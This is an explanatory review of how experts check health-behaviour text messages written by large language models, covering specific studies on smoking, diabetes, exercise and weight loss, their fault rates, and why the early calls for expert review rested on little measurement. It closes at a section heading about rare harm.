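# Expert review of health-behaviour messages written by large language models: need, cost and what it catches

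## What are these messages, and what does expert review of them involve?

A health-behaviour message is a short text meant to help someone change a habit that affects health, such as exercise, diet, smoking, drinking or taking medicine. Most arrive by phone, as a text message or an app notification, and often in 160 characters or fewer, the limit for a single text. For years, researchers and clinicians wrote these messages themselves. Many now use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Their papers often add that an expert should check the messages before anyone receives them. What the expert checks for, and at what stage, determines whether that advice is sound and what it costs to follow.

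Three examples written by people show what these messages are like. *Developing a Customizable Texting Intervention for Diabetes Self-Management* (Robinson, Shell and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme for US military veterans that includes the message "Make it a goal to be active every day!" *Preventing Postpartum Smoking Relapse Among Inner City Women* (Wen, Miller and colleagues, 2014) includes a message telling new mothers who had stopped smoking in pregnancy to "Put away ashtrays, matches, and lighters" and put a family photo in their place. *Design and rationale of the Cardiovascular Health and Text Messaging (CHAT) Study* (Huo, Spatz and colleagues, 2017) describes a pair of trials with heart patients in China, in which a message advised smokers who were finding it hard to quit to try going from 20 cigarettes a day to 15 for a week.

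### Techniques, timing and message banks

The advice about 15 cigarettes applies what psychologists call a behaviour change technique, a defined method of influencing behaviour. This one, "set graded tasks", starts with something easy and raises the difficulty until the person reaches the target. *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology* (Marques, Wright and colleagues, 2024) defines techniques as the smallest parts of a programme that are observable, replicable and able to bring about change on their own. The standard taxonomy, used in more than 5,000 published studies, lists 93 techniques, and the successor that Marques and colleagues built lists 281. Techniques matter to a reviewer because a message can be true, safe and pleasant to read without using the intended technique. A text for self-monitoring, for instance, has to get the person to keep a record of something, and a cheerful remark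 about the benefits of walking does not do that.

Programme designers also work on timing. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a programme that uses a person's current state or situation to choose when to send support and what kind. The usual definition, from *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, is based on providing the right type and amount of support at the right time. *MCMTC*, a paper on how to choose experiments for developing digital programmes, gives a simple example. At four random times a day, an app asks a smoker about urges to smoke. If the smoker reports an urge and is not driving, the app sends a prompt that recommends a way of coping. Otherwise it sends nothing.

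In most JITAIs, software decides when to send a message and picks the text from a message bank, a fixed list of messages that people write and check before the programme starts. Huo and colleagues built a bank of 550 messages, from which software drew six a week at random for each participant over six months. People could therefore read every message before any patient received it. Haag, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Last JITAI?* that a static list soon becomes repetitive, which may weaken the effect and lead people to stop using the programme.

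Live generation avoids the repetition by having an LLM write a new message for one person at the moment of sending. An example in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) went to someone in the middle of exams and suggested keeping a simple log of activity, including short walks between study sessions. A message bank would be unlikely to contain that suggestion, and a reviewer could not have approved the message the week before. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) notes that older systems chose a technique and then filled a fixed template, whereas an LLM can in theory choose the technique and word the message in one step. A reviewer then has to judge the choice of technique as well as the wording.

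### How an LLM writes a message, and why it varies

An LLM writes a message one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given the prompt and the text so far. The software then usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore give different messages. If "walk" is the most likely next word and "stretch" is close behind, one run may produce "walk" and another "stretch", and the rest of each message then builds on that word. When Haag and colleagues tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in June 2023, they allowed for this by giving it the same instructions in ten separate chats. They also limited their findings to the model as it stood that month, because OpenAI kept changing it.

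Researchers can steer the output by putting theory, examples and facts about the recipient into the prompt, or by training the model further on the kind of messages they want. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, the extra training material included 3,268 exercise messages by 25 human experts. Neither method normally fixes the exact words, so an expert who approves a prompt, or twenty sample messages from it, has not approved the other messages it will produce. Researchers can instead generate the messages early and store them in a fixed bank for experts to read, but the messages are then no longer tailored to the moment when they are sent.

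### How experts reviewed messages that people wrote

Expert review of health-behaviour messages is older than LLMs, and the earlier projects show what it turns up when the writers are human.

Robinson and colleagues convened eight clinicians in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. Four came from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which ran the texting service, and four from outside; half of the eight were also members of the research team. They worked in pairs, each with one clinician from the department and one from outside, and each pair took two or three topics. Together they read 536 messages. They rewrote 68, about one in eight, and marked four for removal. Those four concerned type 1 diabetes or urine ketones, but the programme was for people with type 2. They flagged another nine, on weight and exercise, for withdrawal if the recipient became pregnant. The clinicians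 rewrote 15 of the 113 messages that came from the department's existing texting protocols, about the same proportion as for the rest.

The panel missed a problem that appeared in a later trial run with seven patients. Some patients replied to rhetorical questions, such as one about changes to their feet, and the system sent back an error message. The researchers then reworded the questions as instructions.

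A stroke-prevention project in Australia arranged its experts in a line. Kilkenny, Freak‐Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Health Text Message System to Support Stroke Prevention*, had 121 messages and eight reviewers, among them a dietitian, a general practitioner, a specialist in health literacy and a person who had lived with stroke. Each read the messages within their own expertise, at least three people saw every message, and the team worked in one reviewer's comments before passing the text to the next. Each reviewer took two to three weeks, so eight turns without overlap would come to four months at the least. One draft had read "Take out is high in salt = recipe for stroke". After review it became a statement that salty takeaway food can be a recipe for stroke, which is better English and also a weaker and more accurate claim. (This set is not wholly free of AI, since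 the team used ChatGPT to shorten messages and make them easier to read.)

Wen and colleagues began with 204 messages. Two health-literacy experts simplified the language. Thirty women from the intended audience then commented on the messages, and the team dropped 17 that the women had rated poorly. After these steps, a panel of seven, mostly specialists in smoking cessation and health communication, reviewed the list. Their comments still led the team to slightly change half of the messages and remove 21 more. Most of the changes were for clarity. The team changed a sentence saying that women who smoke "live about 14.5 years less" to say that women who don't smoke live about 15 years more.

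In a project on exercise and sleep for Hispanic adolescents with obesity, the experts never saw most of the text. Soltero, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *An SMS Text Message–Based Type 2 Diabetes Prevention Program for Hispanic Adolescents*, had 116 messages and six expert reviewers, and judged that reading all 116 would be too great a burden. They sent out 34, with at least two experts on each. Their justification was that the content followed much the same pattern from week to week, which is reasonable for a bank that one team has written to a schedule. The experts found all 34 suitable for the age group and the culture. They also found that nine did not follow the intended theory of motivation, that six lacked the techniques the adolescents had asked for, and that six did not properly address the obstacles to exercise and sleep. (The paper's abstract restates some of these findings as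 counts out of 116, but the experts read 34.)

Careful teams wrote all of these messages, usually from published guidelines and over several drafts, and experts still changed many of them. The share of an LLM's messages that experts edit is therefore weak evidence about LLMs unless the same experts also read human-written messages under the same instructions. Robinson and colleagues asked their panel mainly about safety and appropriateness, and the panel rewrote an eighth of the messages. Wen and colleagues invited suggestions on wording, and half of the messages changed. The different instructions probably explain more of this gap than the quality of the drafts does.

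### Three activities that go by the name of review

Papers on LLM-written messages use "review" for at least three activities, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

Often the people who wrote the prompt also check the messages. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a trial of reminders to log meals. The researchers used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to help draft three banks of 15 reminders, and refined the wording themselves to match the theory behind each bank. They then had 100 people online rate every reminder on two seven-point scales. For instance, they kept a reminder about losing a reward only if it averaged above 5 for that theme and below 4 for the theme of building a routine. This is a thorough check that each reminder conveys the right idea. It would not expose a false medical claim, but a reminder to log a meal is unlikely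 to contain one.

Checking messages becomes harder for authors when a model can produce so many so quickly. Cushing, a researcher whose team used ChatGPT to write content about asthma medication for a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), told *Outlook*, the Society of Behavioral Medicine's newsletter, that in five minutes they had ten times as much content as they would normally have produced, and that the work would otherwise have taken six months. The team went on to a survey and focus groups, which take longer than generating the text.

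In expert rating, specialists score messages for a study, and their scores do not decide what is sent. Haag and colleagues invented three cardiac patients and put each in five situations. For each situation, GPT-4 supplied ten responses, as did a group of ten laypeople and a group of ten health professionals, making 450 in all. A separate group of 11 health professionals and 27 laypeople scored them. GPT-4's responses averaged 5.46 out of 7 for appropriateness, and the professionals' averaged 4.59. No patient received any of the messages. Ratings like these are good for comparing sources of text, but a source with a high average can still produce a few unacceptable messages, and nobody in a rating study has the job of stopping them.

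In pre-delivery review, a qualified person reads a message and approves, edits or rejects it before the recipient sees it. The safety advice usually refers to this kind of review. The panels for the human-written banks did something similar, though in most cases they made recommendations and the research team made the final decision. A bank needs this review only once, whereas live generation requires it for every message, while the recipient is waiting or the right moment to send it is passing.

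Published examples of pre-delivery review with LLM-written health-behaviour messages are hard to find. Better measurements come from clinicians' use of portal drafts, which are AI-written replies to patients' messages in an electronic health record that the clinician can edit, send or discard. Even there, expert rating is easy to confuse with pre-delivery review. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) reports clinicians' ratings of AI replies to 51 patient messages and concludes that human review remains necessary before anything is sent, partly because the raters had occasional concerns about clinical recommendations. These ratings give a reason to want pre-delivery review, but they don't show how well a busy clinician would perform it.

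### What a reviewer looks for

False statements are the most obvious fault to check for. One message from Huo and colleagues tells heart patients with severe chest pain to put one nitroglycerin tablet under the tongue and to seek medical help if the pain has not eased within ten minutes. A mistake in either number could seriously harm a patient, and it takes a clinician to notice one. Overstatement, like the equals sign between takeaway food and stroke, is a milder form of this fault.

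Advice can also be correct in general but unsafe for a particular recipient. The exercise texts that Robinson and colleagues' panel flagged for pregnancy contained no errors. To catch this kind of problem, a reviewer has to know who will receive the message. With a message bank, the panel can attach a condition to the message, as Robinson and colleagues' panel did. With live generation, someone would have to tell the reviewer the recipient's circumstances along with each message.

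Poor fit and tone are less dangerous and harder for experts to judge. Soltero and colleagues' experts asked for the removal of tips that required expensive things such as a bicycle. They judged all 34 messages right for the age group, but a panel of adolescents called the language of only 24 "cool" rather than "cringe". LLMs can also miss the right tone. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, ChatGPT's first weight-loss messages lacked the nuance that coaching needs. The researchers then refined the prompt, and the messages showed more support and empathy.

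The remaining fault is failure to apply the intended technique. Nine of 34 messages did not follow Soltero and colleagues' chosen theory, typically because they failed to build the reader's confidence in being able to carry out the behaviour. Such a message harms nobody, so a doctor checking for safety would have no reason to stop it. Finding the fault takes a behavioural scientist who knows which technique the writer intended.

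## Why did early studies say that experts must check the messages?

The advice to have experts check the messages dates from the first two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In one early project, two researchers wrote lessons with ChatGPT and reflected on the experience. In another, a team generated more than a thousand text messages and measured them with software. Both teams concluded that human experts must read the text, but neither measured what such reading achieves.

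### Thirteen lessons for parents

Willms and Liu (2024), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT to Create Just-in-Time Adaptive Physical Activity*, describe work at the University of Victoria in Canada in March and April 2023. They needed content for a ten-week phone app to help parents get children aged 8 to 12 moving. The app was a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), in which a decision tree would pick lessons according to how active the child had been, how much the parent had supported that activity, and how motivated and confident the parent felt. A tree with many branches needs many lessons, which are slow to write, so the researchers used ChatGPT. The lessons were longer than text messages, but all 13 existed before any parent opened the app, so they amounted to a small message bank.

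The lessons followed Multi-Process Action Control (M-PAC), a theory of why people who intend to exercise often don't. It distinguishes reflective processes (such as expecting the activity to be pleasant), regulatory processes (such as planning) and reflexive processes (such as habit). Willms and Liu started with broad prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain the theory, and moved on to narrower ones that set the length, tone and reading level. They compared the answers with earlier literature and with older lessons built on the same theory. Once they judged a lesson acceptable and accurate, they loaded it into Pathverse, a tool for building health apps without writing code.

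They used autoethnography, which means they studied their own experience. They kept field notes, met to compare them, and sorted their impressions under acceptability and ease of use. They were satisfied overall, finding that the accuracy and relevance were acceptable, the tone matched what they had asked for, and ChatGPT produced nothing inappropriate. But ChatGPT sometimes supplied false academic references, which they called a serious issue. Some answers were also vague, for example when they asked for activity programmes "in my area". They suggested that the vagueness may be explained by the model's training data, which ended in September 2021, but a model that doesn't know where the user lives would have struggled with that request anyway.

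From this experience and a literature search they drew six steps for other researchers:

1. Choose the behaviour to change.
2. Choose a theory of behaviour change.
3. Design the structure of the programme.
4. Put the structure and the theory into ChatGPT as prompts.
5. Revise what comes back.
6. Customise it for the app.

Willms and Liu include checking in their fifth step, where they advise researchers to compare the output with the literature and confirm that the references are accurate. Elsewhere they mention a panel of experts as another way to check the output. In the abstract, they say more firmly that "expert review is crucial to ensure accuracy and relevancy" before anyone delivers such content.

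One of Willms and Liu's printed examples seems to contain a third fault. They asked ChatGPT for a fun article on parents' capabilities, based on M-PAC. Its answer, written for parents, lists the theory's three key components as instrumental, regulatory and motivational support. By Willms and Liu's own account of the theory, only "regulatory" is right. The example is raw output, and they may well have corrected it before it reached the app. But they don't list this error among the faults, even though misstating the theory is a more serious problem for a theory-based lesson than a vague answer about local programmes.

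### Two months against a year

Willms and Liu write that ChatGPT shortened content development to two months, "the bulk of which was spent on reviewing the content by experts". They say earlier projects typically took 12 to 15 months, but that figure covers the work from the formative phase to pilot testing, not just content development.

The 12-month figure comes from *Texting for Health* (Hingle, Nichter and colleagues, 2013), which reports nine focus groups, four classroom discussions and an eight-week pilot within that year. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Teenagers are picky about texting for mHealth*, 59 adolescents joined the focus groups, 86 the discussions and 32 the pilot, and the team produced more than 300 messages. Hingle told the outlet that the researchers had realised they "didn't know the first thing" about the tone or information that teenagers wanted. Much of the year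 therefore went on learning what teenagers wanted, and writing messages faster does little to shorten that work. Of the two projects behind the 15-month figure, one built web support for women with type 1 diabetes in pregnancy and early motherhood, and the other built a support service for people with early dementia. Neither was about physical activity. Willms and Liu's two months included no interviews, focus groups or pilot.

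A later paper, *Co‐designing a just‐in‐time adaptive mHealth intervention to improve parental support* (Willms, Sui and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller timetable for what appears to be the same app. The team began interviewing parents in August 2022 and finished the prototype about eight months later, in March 2023. That is still quicker than a year but much slower than two months, and usability testing was still to come.

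The two accounts also differ on what ChatGPT did. According to the case study, it generated the lessons, but according to the later paper, the team created the content from the literature and its own earlier trials, and used ChatGPT to help adjust tone and style. The later paper also dates the 13 lessons to January and February 2023, before the case study began.

Willms and Liu did not count the hours spent on the review that supposedly took up "the bulk" of the two months. The later paper includes a log that divides the 320 hours spent building the app by task, but expert review of ChatGPT's text is not listed. The nearest entries are internal testing and the corrections that followed, which included spelling, images and software bugs. Some reading may have gone unlogged, since the log recorded the research assistant's hours and Liu was the other reviewer. But "the bulk" is an impression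 and can't serve as an estimate of review burden.

### What the observations support

Willms and Liu saw false references, which shows that somebody has to check the references. Their conclusion goes further and requires an expert to check the whole text.

To support this claim, they would have needed to count the faults in the drafts and the faults that remained after review, but they report neither. "Some occasions" could mean two references in a hundred or half of them. The two reviewers had also written the prompts, and no outsider reread the lessons, so nobody knows what they missed. There was also no unreviewed version for comparison. A second pair of experts could have scored the lessons before and after review, without knowing which was which and without putting any family at risk.

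The study is also weak evidence that the reader must be an expert. Willms and Liu worried most about nonexistent journal articles, which take the least expertise to catch because a student with a search engine can discover that they don't exist. Only someone who knows M-PAC would notice that ChatGPT has misdescribed it.

Their sentence about expert review is therefore a recommendation to other researchers, based on what two people saw and what they feared might happen. The case study doesn't provide the data needed to calculate how many errors reviewers catch or miss. If a study reported, to use invented figures, that 14 of 200 drafts contained a false statement and that reviewers corrected 11 and missed three, readers could calculate a detection rate of 79% and a residual error rate of 1.5%, and decide whether the review was worth the time.

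### The case for checking anyway

A recommendation can be right without a measurement behind it, and this one has a good deal in its favour.

The language models of 2023 sometimes invented references. *A Systematic Review on the Potential of AI and ChatGPT* (2024), which covers AI support for parents, describes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 had deficient references for 58% of the questions and sometimes made up articles or links. Text messages rarely cite anything, so most recipients would never see this fault, but its cause can also produce errors in the advice. An LLM picks probable words, so it can produce a plausible title and author for an article that doesn't exist. It can produce a wrong dose or waiting time in the same way, and the error reads as smoothly as correct advice.

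Skipping review saves the researchers time, but the recipient bears the harm if a message is wrong. That person didn't choose the model, may see the message under the name of a university or clinic, and often can't check it. It seems reasonable to expect the sender to show that the text is safe, and in 2023 the obvious way to try was to read it.

How far this argument goes depends on how many people receive each message. Suppose that a share *p* of messages is harmful, that reviewers catch a share *d* of those, that each message goes to *n* people, and that a harmful message does damage *h* to each of them. Reviewing one message then prevents, on average, damage of

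*p* × *d* × *n* × *h*

and the review is worthwhile if this exceeds the cost of the reading. For a message bank, *n* may be in the hundreds or thousands, so even a very small *p* can justify the work. With live generation *n* is 1, so the same reading has to pay for itself with a single recipient. Willms and Liu had a bank of 13 lessons, which is about the most favourable case there is. The argument also fails if *d* is close to zero, and they did not measure *d*.

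*Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful* (Suffoletto, 2024), a viewpoint article on health programmes delivered by text message, nevertheless gives similar advice for LLMs that hold live conversations with patients. Suffoletto, an emergency physician at Stanford, suggests guardrails to stop the model from producing harmful content, followed by a trained member of the research team who reviews every message and can edit it. The article offers no data on how often that person would step in or how long patients would wait for a reply. It also asks only for a trained team member, not an expert.

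### 1,150 diabetes messages, checked by software

The second early project was much larger and led to the same advice in a different way. In *Behavioral Nudging With Generative AI for Content Development*, Harrison, Lapteva and Bibin (2024) used GPT-3.5, the model family behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, to generate messages encouraging people with type 2 diabetes to take their medicine. They started from 46 behaviour change techniques that an earlier systematic review had linked to taking medicines.

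The team kept one part of the prompt almost the same throughout. In it, they told the model to act as a diabetes specialist, to keep messages friendly, professional and very short, to write for an eighth grader (a pupil of about 13), and to prioritise the technique over everything else. In a second part, they gave the name and definition of one technique, with examples and related theory where these existed. The model wrote 25 messages for each technique, 1,150 in all. The team set the "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero so that others could reproduce the results. They tried more than 300 versions of the prompt at a cost of about $10, and the final run cost seven cents.

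Harrison and colleagues then ran three checks, all of them automatic:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Length of 160 characters or fewer | 1,034 of 1,150 (90%) |
| Reading level of eighth grade or below | 688 of 1,150 (60%), or 928 (81%) if the word "medication" is ignored |
| Variety of meaning, against 124 messages that researchers wrote for a diabetes prevention programme | Comparable |

Ignoring the word "medication" is reasonable, since people who take medication know it. But none of the three checks can detect a false or unsafe statement, so a short, simple message telling patients to double their dose would pass them all.

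The sample that the team printed contains faults that a human reviewer might have caught. One message advises taking the medication with a meal or snack to prevent an upset stomach. That suits metformin, the most common first drug for type 2 diabetes, but patients have to take semaglutide tablets on an empty stomach. All five messages for another technique, feedback on outcomes, open with praise such as "Great job!", which would be wrong for anyone who had skipped the medication. Of the five for self-monitoring of behaviour, one asks people to check their blood sugar, which is an outcome and belongs under a different technique. Another asks them to set phone reminders, which isn't self-monitoring because it doesn't record what they do. None of these faults is alarming, but reviewers of human-written messages look for the same kinds, and they appeared in a sample of only about 30 messages.

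Harrison and colleagues call human checkpoints "indispensable" before, during and after the use of AI, and write that researchers and domain experts must meticulously review the content for accuracy, safety and equity. They did not carry out this review, but describe it as the next step, for a team of behavioural scientists and other specialists who would also check whether each message uses its intended technique. They base their argument for review on general risks, not on a count of bad messages among the 1,150. They cite another work for the claim that nobody can guarantee fully reliable and safe output from an LLM, and point out that misinformation can have dire consequences for patients.

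The advice also reflects a practice that predates LLMs. Harrison and colleagues describe their project as part of a process for developing text-message programmes that other researchers published in 2015, years before ChatGPT. The steps are audience research, writing, review and a pretest, and then revision. Harrison and colleagues automated the writing and kept the review. Using an LLM is no reason to drop a step that careful teams already applied to their own drafts. But because teams would have reviewed the messages anyway, the fact that they did so isn't evidence that LLM-written messages need more checking than others.

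### How the advice became a finding

From the start, Willms and Liu reviewed everything ChatGPT wrote, and they recommended that others do the same. Later papers, however, have tended to report the need for review as something the early studies discovered. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* notes how quickly ChatGPT produced Willms and Liu's 13 lessons and adds in brackets that "expert review was still necessary". A reader would take this to mean that the researchers had tried to do without review and found they couldn't.

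*Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?* is a systematic review that includes 13 studies of AI-written health content. The recurrent limitations it lists, especially for people with several chronic conditions or impaired function, include outputs that were "often generic, incomplete, or required expert review". Raters can score a text as generic or incomplete, but "required expert review" is a judgement about what to do with the text, and someone may have made it after counting errors or before looking for any. Readers can't see that difference when the phrase appears in a list of results, so ten papers that repeat the advice may look like ten pieces of evidence when several of them have only passed it on.

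### What later models changed

Both projects used models from early 2023. Willms and Liu call theirs ChatGPT-3, and its September 2021 training cut-off fits the GPT-3.5 family. Harrison and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 dated 1 March 2023. The papers came out in February and October 2024, when the models were already old, and by late 2026 the models are several generations behind. Willms and Liu warned that their case might have limited application within a few years.

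The same laboratory published an update in April 2026, with both of them as co-authors. In *Creating customized chatbots with ChatGPT to promote physical activity*, O'Malley, Halley and colleagues (2026) reported that newer models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generally reason better, are more accurate and follow instructions more reliably than GPT-3.5. Researchers can now also upload guidelines for the model to draw on, and let it search the web. Either should make invented references less common, although web search can bring in unreliable pages, and switching it off risks out-of-date advice. O'Malley and colleagues still regard hallucination, the confident statement of something false, as a concern, and say that built-in safeguards don't fully prevent harmful or inaccurate output.

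Their advice on review is milder than it was in 2024. They write that researchers "may" have people review and refine a chatbot's outputs, as one of several ways of evaluating it. The change could be due to better models or to the format, since nobody can approve a chatbot's replies in advance as Willms and Liu approved 13 lessons. They also found that most human evaluations of such systems judge relevance and coherence, and that far fewer look for harms such as bias, toxicity or hallucination.

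## How often do experts find fault with the messages?

Neither Willms and Liu nor Harrison and colleagues counted faults when they recommended expert review. In later studies, specialists mostly gave LLM-written messages good scores. One group of tobacco treatment specialists judged whether messages were ready to use, which is close to what a reviewer decides. They judged 71% of ChatGPT's messages ready, so they would have held back 29%. But they would also have held back 52% of the messages that human experts had written for earlier clinical trials, so the 29% can hardly be a count of dangerous messages.

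### Smoking messages that specialists would not send

Calle, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Driven Healthcare*, wanted a large supply of new messages so that a quit-smoking programme would not have to repeat any. They began with five freely available models, all small by current standards. They showed each model four examples from a library of 899 expert-written messages, tried five versions of the instruction, and ran each combination 100 times, which produced 21,638 messages.

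Software then removed 10,080 messages, leaving 11,558. It discarded near-copies, messages shorter than six words, and messages with an underscore (a blank for someone to fill in). It also discarded messages containing the word "app", because some of the examples promoted a phone app. Much of the loss came from one version of the prompt, which put the instruction after the examples; 73% of its output was near-copies. The software did not check whether messages were true, so the number discarded is not a count of errors.

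In the second stage, the team adjusted the settings that control randomness. In the third, they added ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and the filter removed only four of its 493 messages. Seven certified tobacco treatment specialists then read 100 messages each, drawn at random from the expert library and the filtered output of all six models. Each of these seven sources supplied about 100 messages in total. The specialists scored each message from 1 to 10 for quality, accuracy, credibility and persuasiveness, and answered yes or no to whether it met the standards of their training and was ready for use.

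| Who wrote the messages | Judged ready to use |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% |
| Human experts | 48% |
| OPT-30B | 40% |
| OPT-13B | 33% |
| OPT-6.7B | 25% |
| GPT-J-6B | 22% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 19% |

ChatGPT also beat the experts on quality (7.46 against 6.47) and did about as well on the other three scales.

The examples that Calle and colleagues printed suggest that specialists judged messages "not ready" because of nonsense, disputed facts or matters of taste. One message from BLOOM that had passed the filter was nonsense: "If you start smoking in the morning, you have more chances of quitting." A message by a human expert advised smokers to ride out the urge and not to fool themselves about having "just one cigarette". It scored 2 out of 10 for accuracy, although this is ordinary advice. A ChatGPT message said that people who quit save money on cigarettes and, in the long run, on healthcare.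 It scored 10 for quality and 1 for accuracy. The specialist may have doubted the claim about healthcare costs, but the message seems harmless.

How often the specialists found fault also depended on who was reading. Each message seems to have had only one reader, so we can't tell how often a second specialist would have disagreed. The comparison between sources is still fair, because every specialist read messages from a mixture of sources, but a stricter or more lenient group would have shifted all seven percentages. The specialists also didn't know what situation each message was for, and Calle and colleagues accept that this weakened the ratings of persuasiveness. For example, a message about stress eating during withdrawal may look odd without that context.

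*COACH meets QUORUM* (2026) had six experts rate 50 samples of AI-written health counselling, with two experts on each sample. The strictest expert's scores for correctness averaged 2.75 and the most lenient expert's averaged 4.88. The experts read different samples, which may explain part of the gap, but the paper attributes it mainly to differences in strictness. If a team relies on one reviewer, the rejection rate is therefore likely to reflect that person's standards as well as the quality of the messages.

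### Comparisons with clinicians' own writing

In the cardiac rehabilitation study by Haag and colleagues, both professional and lay raters rated GPT-4's responses above those of health professionals and laypeople on every scale. The closest the study comes to counting harm is in its analysis of the raters' optional comments. Haag and colleagues found hints of risky advice in 3% of the professional raters' comments on GPT-4's responses and 11% of their comments on health professionals' responses. If these percentages are based on the 78 and 74 comments that the professional raters left, they amount to about two and eight comments.

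One of these comments concerned a GPT-4 message that suggested a light walk to someone recovering from a cold. The rater would have preferred rest, which is a sensible objection and a mild one for a cardiac patient. Raters did not have to write down the problems they spotted, so 3% is not an error rate. Most responses also had only one professional rater, so the study could not measure agreement among professionals. Three laypeople rated each response, and they agreed moderately. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a review, calls the study internally rigorous but points out that it involved no real patients and did not measure changes in behaviour.

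Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Artificial Intelligence–Generated and Clinician-Created Personalized Self-Management Guidance*, used the records of 50 real patients with knee osteoarthritis, the wearing down of the joint. Two orthopaedic specialists each wrote self-management guidance for 25 of the patients, and GPT-4 wrote guidance for all 50. Two other clinicians scored the 100 texts, which were full educational documents much longer than a phone message, without knowing who had written each one. GPT-4's guidance scored higher than the specialists' on safety, with a median of 61 out of 100 against 50, and on accuracy, with a mean of 5.31 against 4.76.

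Neither scale counts errors. Du and colleagues scored accuracy by giving points for each treatment a text mentioned, based on the recommendations of five professional societies. A treatment that at least four societies strongly recommend adds 2 points, one that at least four strongly advise against subtracts 2, and weaker or less widely shared recommendations count for less. A text can therefore score higher by mentioning more recommended treatments, and one good recommendation can cancel out a bad one. A wrong dose of a recommended drug would not lower the score.

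The safety scale has five parts worth 20 points each: medication, other treatments, lifestyle, psychological support and disease management. GPT-4's median was about 12 points per part, below the 16 needed for "very safe", but specialists with at least ten years' experience averaged only about 10. Du and colleagues used the same five headings to score how comprehensive each text was, so a text with nothing on psychological support may have lost safety points for the omission. The result is good evidence that GPT-4's guidance compared well with what busy specialists wrote, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 texts contained something unsafe.

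A more recent study tested texts that were closer to phone messages. In *Quality of AI-generated exercise awareness messages for older adults*, Bayala, Ouedraogo and colleagues (2026) asked three models in July 2025 for texts of at most 150 words about exercising with each of 13 chronic conditions. A geriatrician and a sports physician, who did not know which model had written each text, scored the 39 texts from 1 to 5 against an international consensus on exercise. Average accuracy was 4.58 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.08 for GPT-4o and 3.31 for DeepSeek-R1. Both physicians gave all 39 texts full marks for containing no invented or erroneous information.

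The texts scored 3.31 for accuracy but 5 for containing no errors. This is most likely because the accuracy scale measured agreement with the consensus, so a text lost points for leaving out advice it should have given. Such omissions are a fault in guidance for someone with heart failure, and a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss them. The physicians may also have judged clarity poorly. Both gave GPT-4o a perfect 5 for being easy for older adults to follow, but a standard readability formula put its texts at about an eleventh-grade level, at least three grades above the level usually recommended for patients.

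### What recipients can judge

Recipients notice things that experts miss, as the adolescents on Soltero and colleagues' panel did. Recipients' ratings of LLM-written messages are useful for judging tone and fit.

In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, 87 adults in a weight-loss trial each rated the helpfulness of ten messages, five by an experienced coach and five by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Among the first 47 participants, 66% of ratings for ChatGPT's messages were at least 3 out of 5, compared with 89% for the coach's. The researchers then told ChatGPT to be encouraging and empathetic, with some humour, and showed the new messages to the other 40 participants. This time 82% of ratings for ChatGPT's messages were at least 3, compared with 88% for the coach's. The abstract says the AI messages matched the human ones, but the coach's average rating was still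 higher by a small, statistically significant margin.

The participants noticed when messages lacked context. One complained that a message made assumptions and asked, "What if this person were on vacation". Another message told the reader to stay between 1,350 and 1,650 calories a day, a range the researchers had supplied. Readers can judge whether such advice is motivating, but few could tell whether the range is safe for someone with their medical history, and the survey did not ask them to.

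Surveys of recipients usually ask about helpfulness or appeal. *Rapid Development and Testing of Behavioral Text Message Reminders for Antidepressant Adherence* describes a test in which 181 adults with depression rated 83 reminders, about half of them AI-written, on how much each would help them remember their medicine. Patients are the right people to judge that, but they may not know whether a reminder gives correct advice about a missed dose. Calle and colleagues cite research in which non-expert raters paid more attention to length and grammar than to accuracy.

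*Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity* (Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, in which 630 adults aged 40 and over read 80 AI-written messages and picked out any that were culturally insensitive or had other faults. They found cultural insensitivity in 4.9% of 49,859 judgements and a quality problem in 6.1% of 49,894. According to the University of Michigan's *A pocket-sized personal trainer*, most of the quality complaints were about relevance. A message about dancing drew the comment "I don't dance", and one about standing up for the morning coffee drew "I don't drink coffee".

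There were many judgements but only 80 messages. A rate of 4.9% could mean that everyone objected to the same four messages, in which case the team should delete them. It could also mean that about 31 of the 630 people objected to each message, in which case every message suits most people and no deletion would help. The comments about coffee and dancing suggest the second explanation, and an expert reading the messages in advance could do little about that kind of fault. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) describes a design better suited to judging fit, in which 90 people recalled five moments from the past week and rated messages written for those moments.

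Knowing that AI wrote a message also affects how people judge it. Among the participants whom Tabaczynski and colleagues told about the AI, those with more favourable attitudes to it flagged more messages as insensitive. In Haag and colleagues' study, professionals rated the appropriateness of GPT-4's responses at 5.61 on average when they didn't know the source and 4.44 when they did, though with so few responses the difference may be due to chance. Reviewers in a real programme will normally know that a machine wrote the text, so the blind ratings may understate how much they would reject.

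Like most raters, these participants did not see raw output. The Michigan team went through about 18 rounds of internal review before the survey, revising prompts and checking messages. In the weight-loss study, the researchers chose some of ChatGPT's messages from several answers to the same prompt. Both are sensible ways to prepare a study, but they mean that participants rated messages somebody had already checked. The ratings are probably higher than they would be for a system that sends whatever the model writes first.

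### Why a good average says little about rare harm

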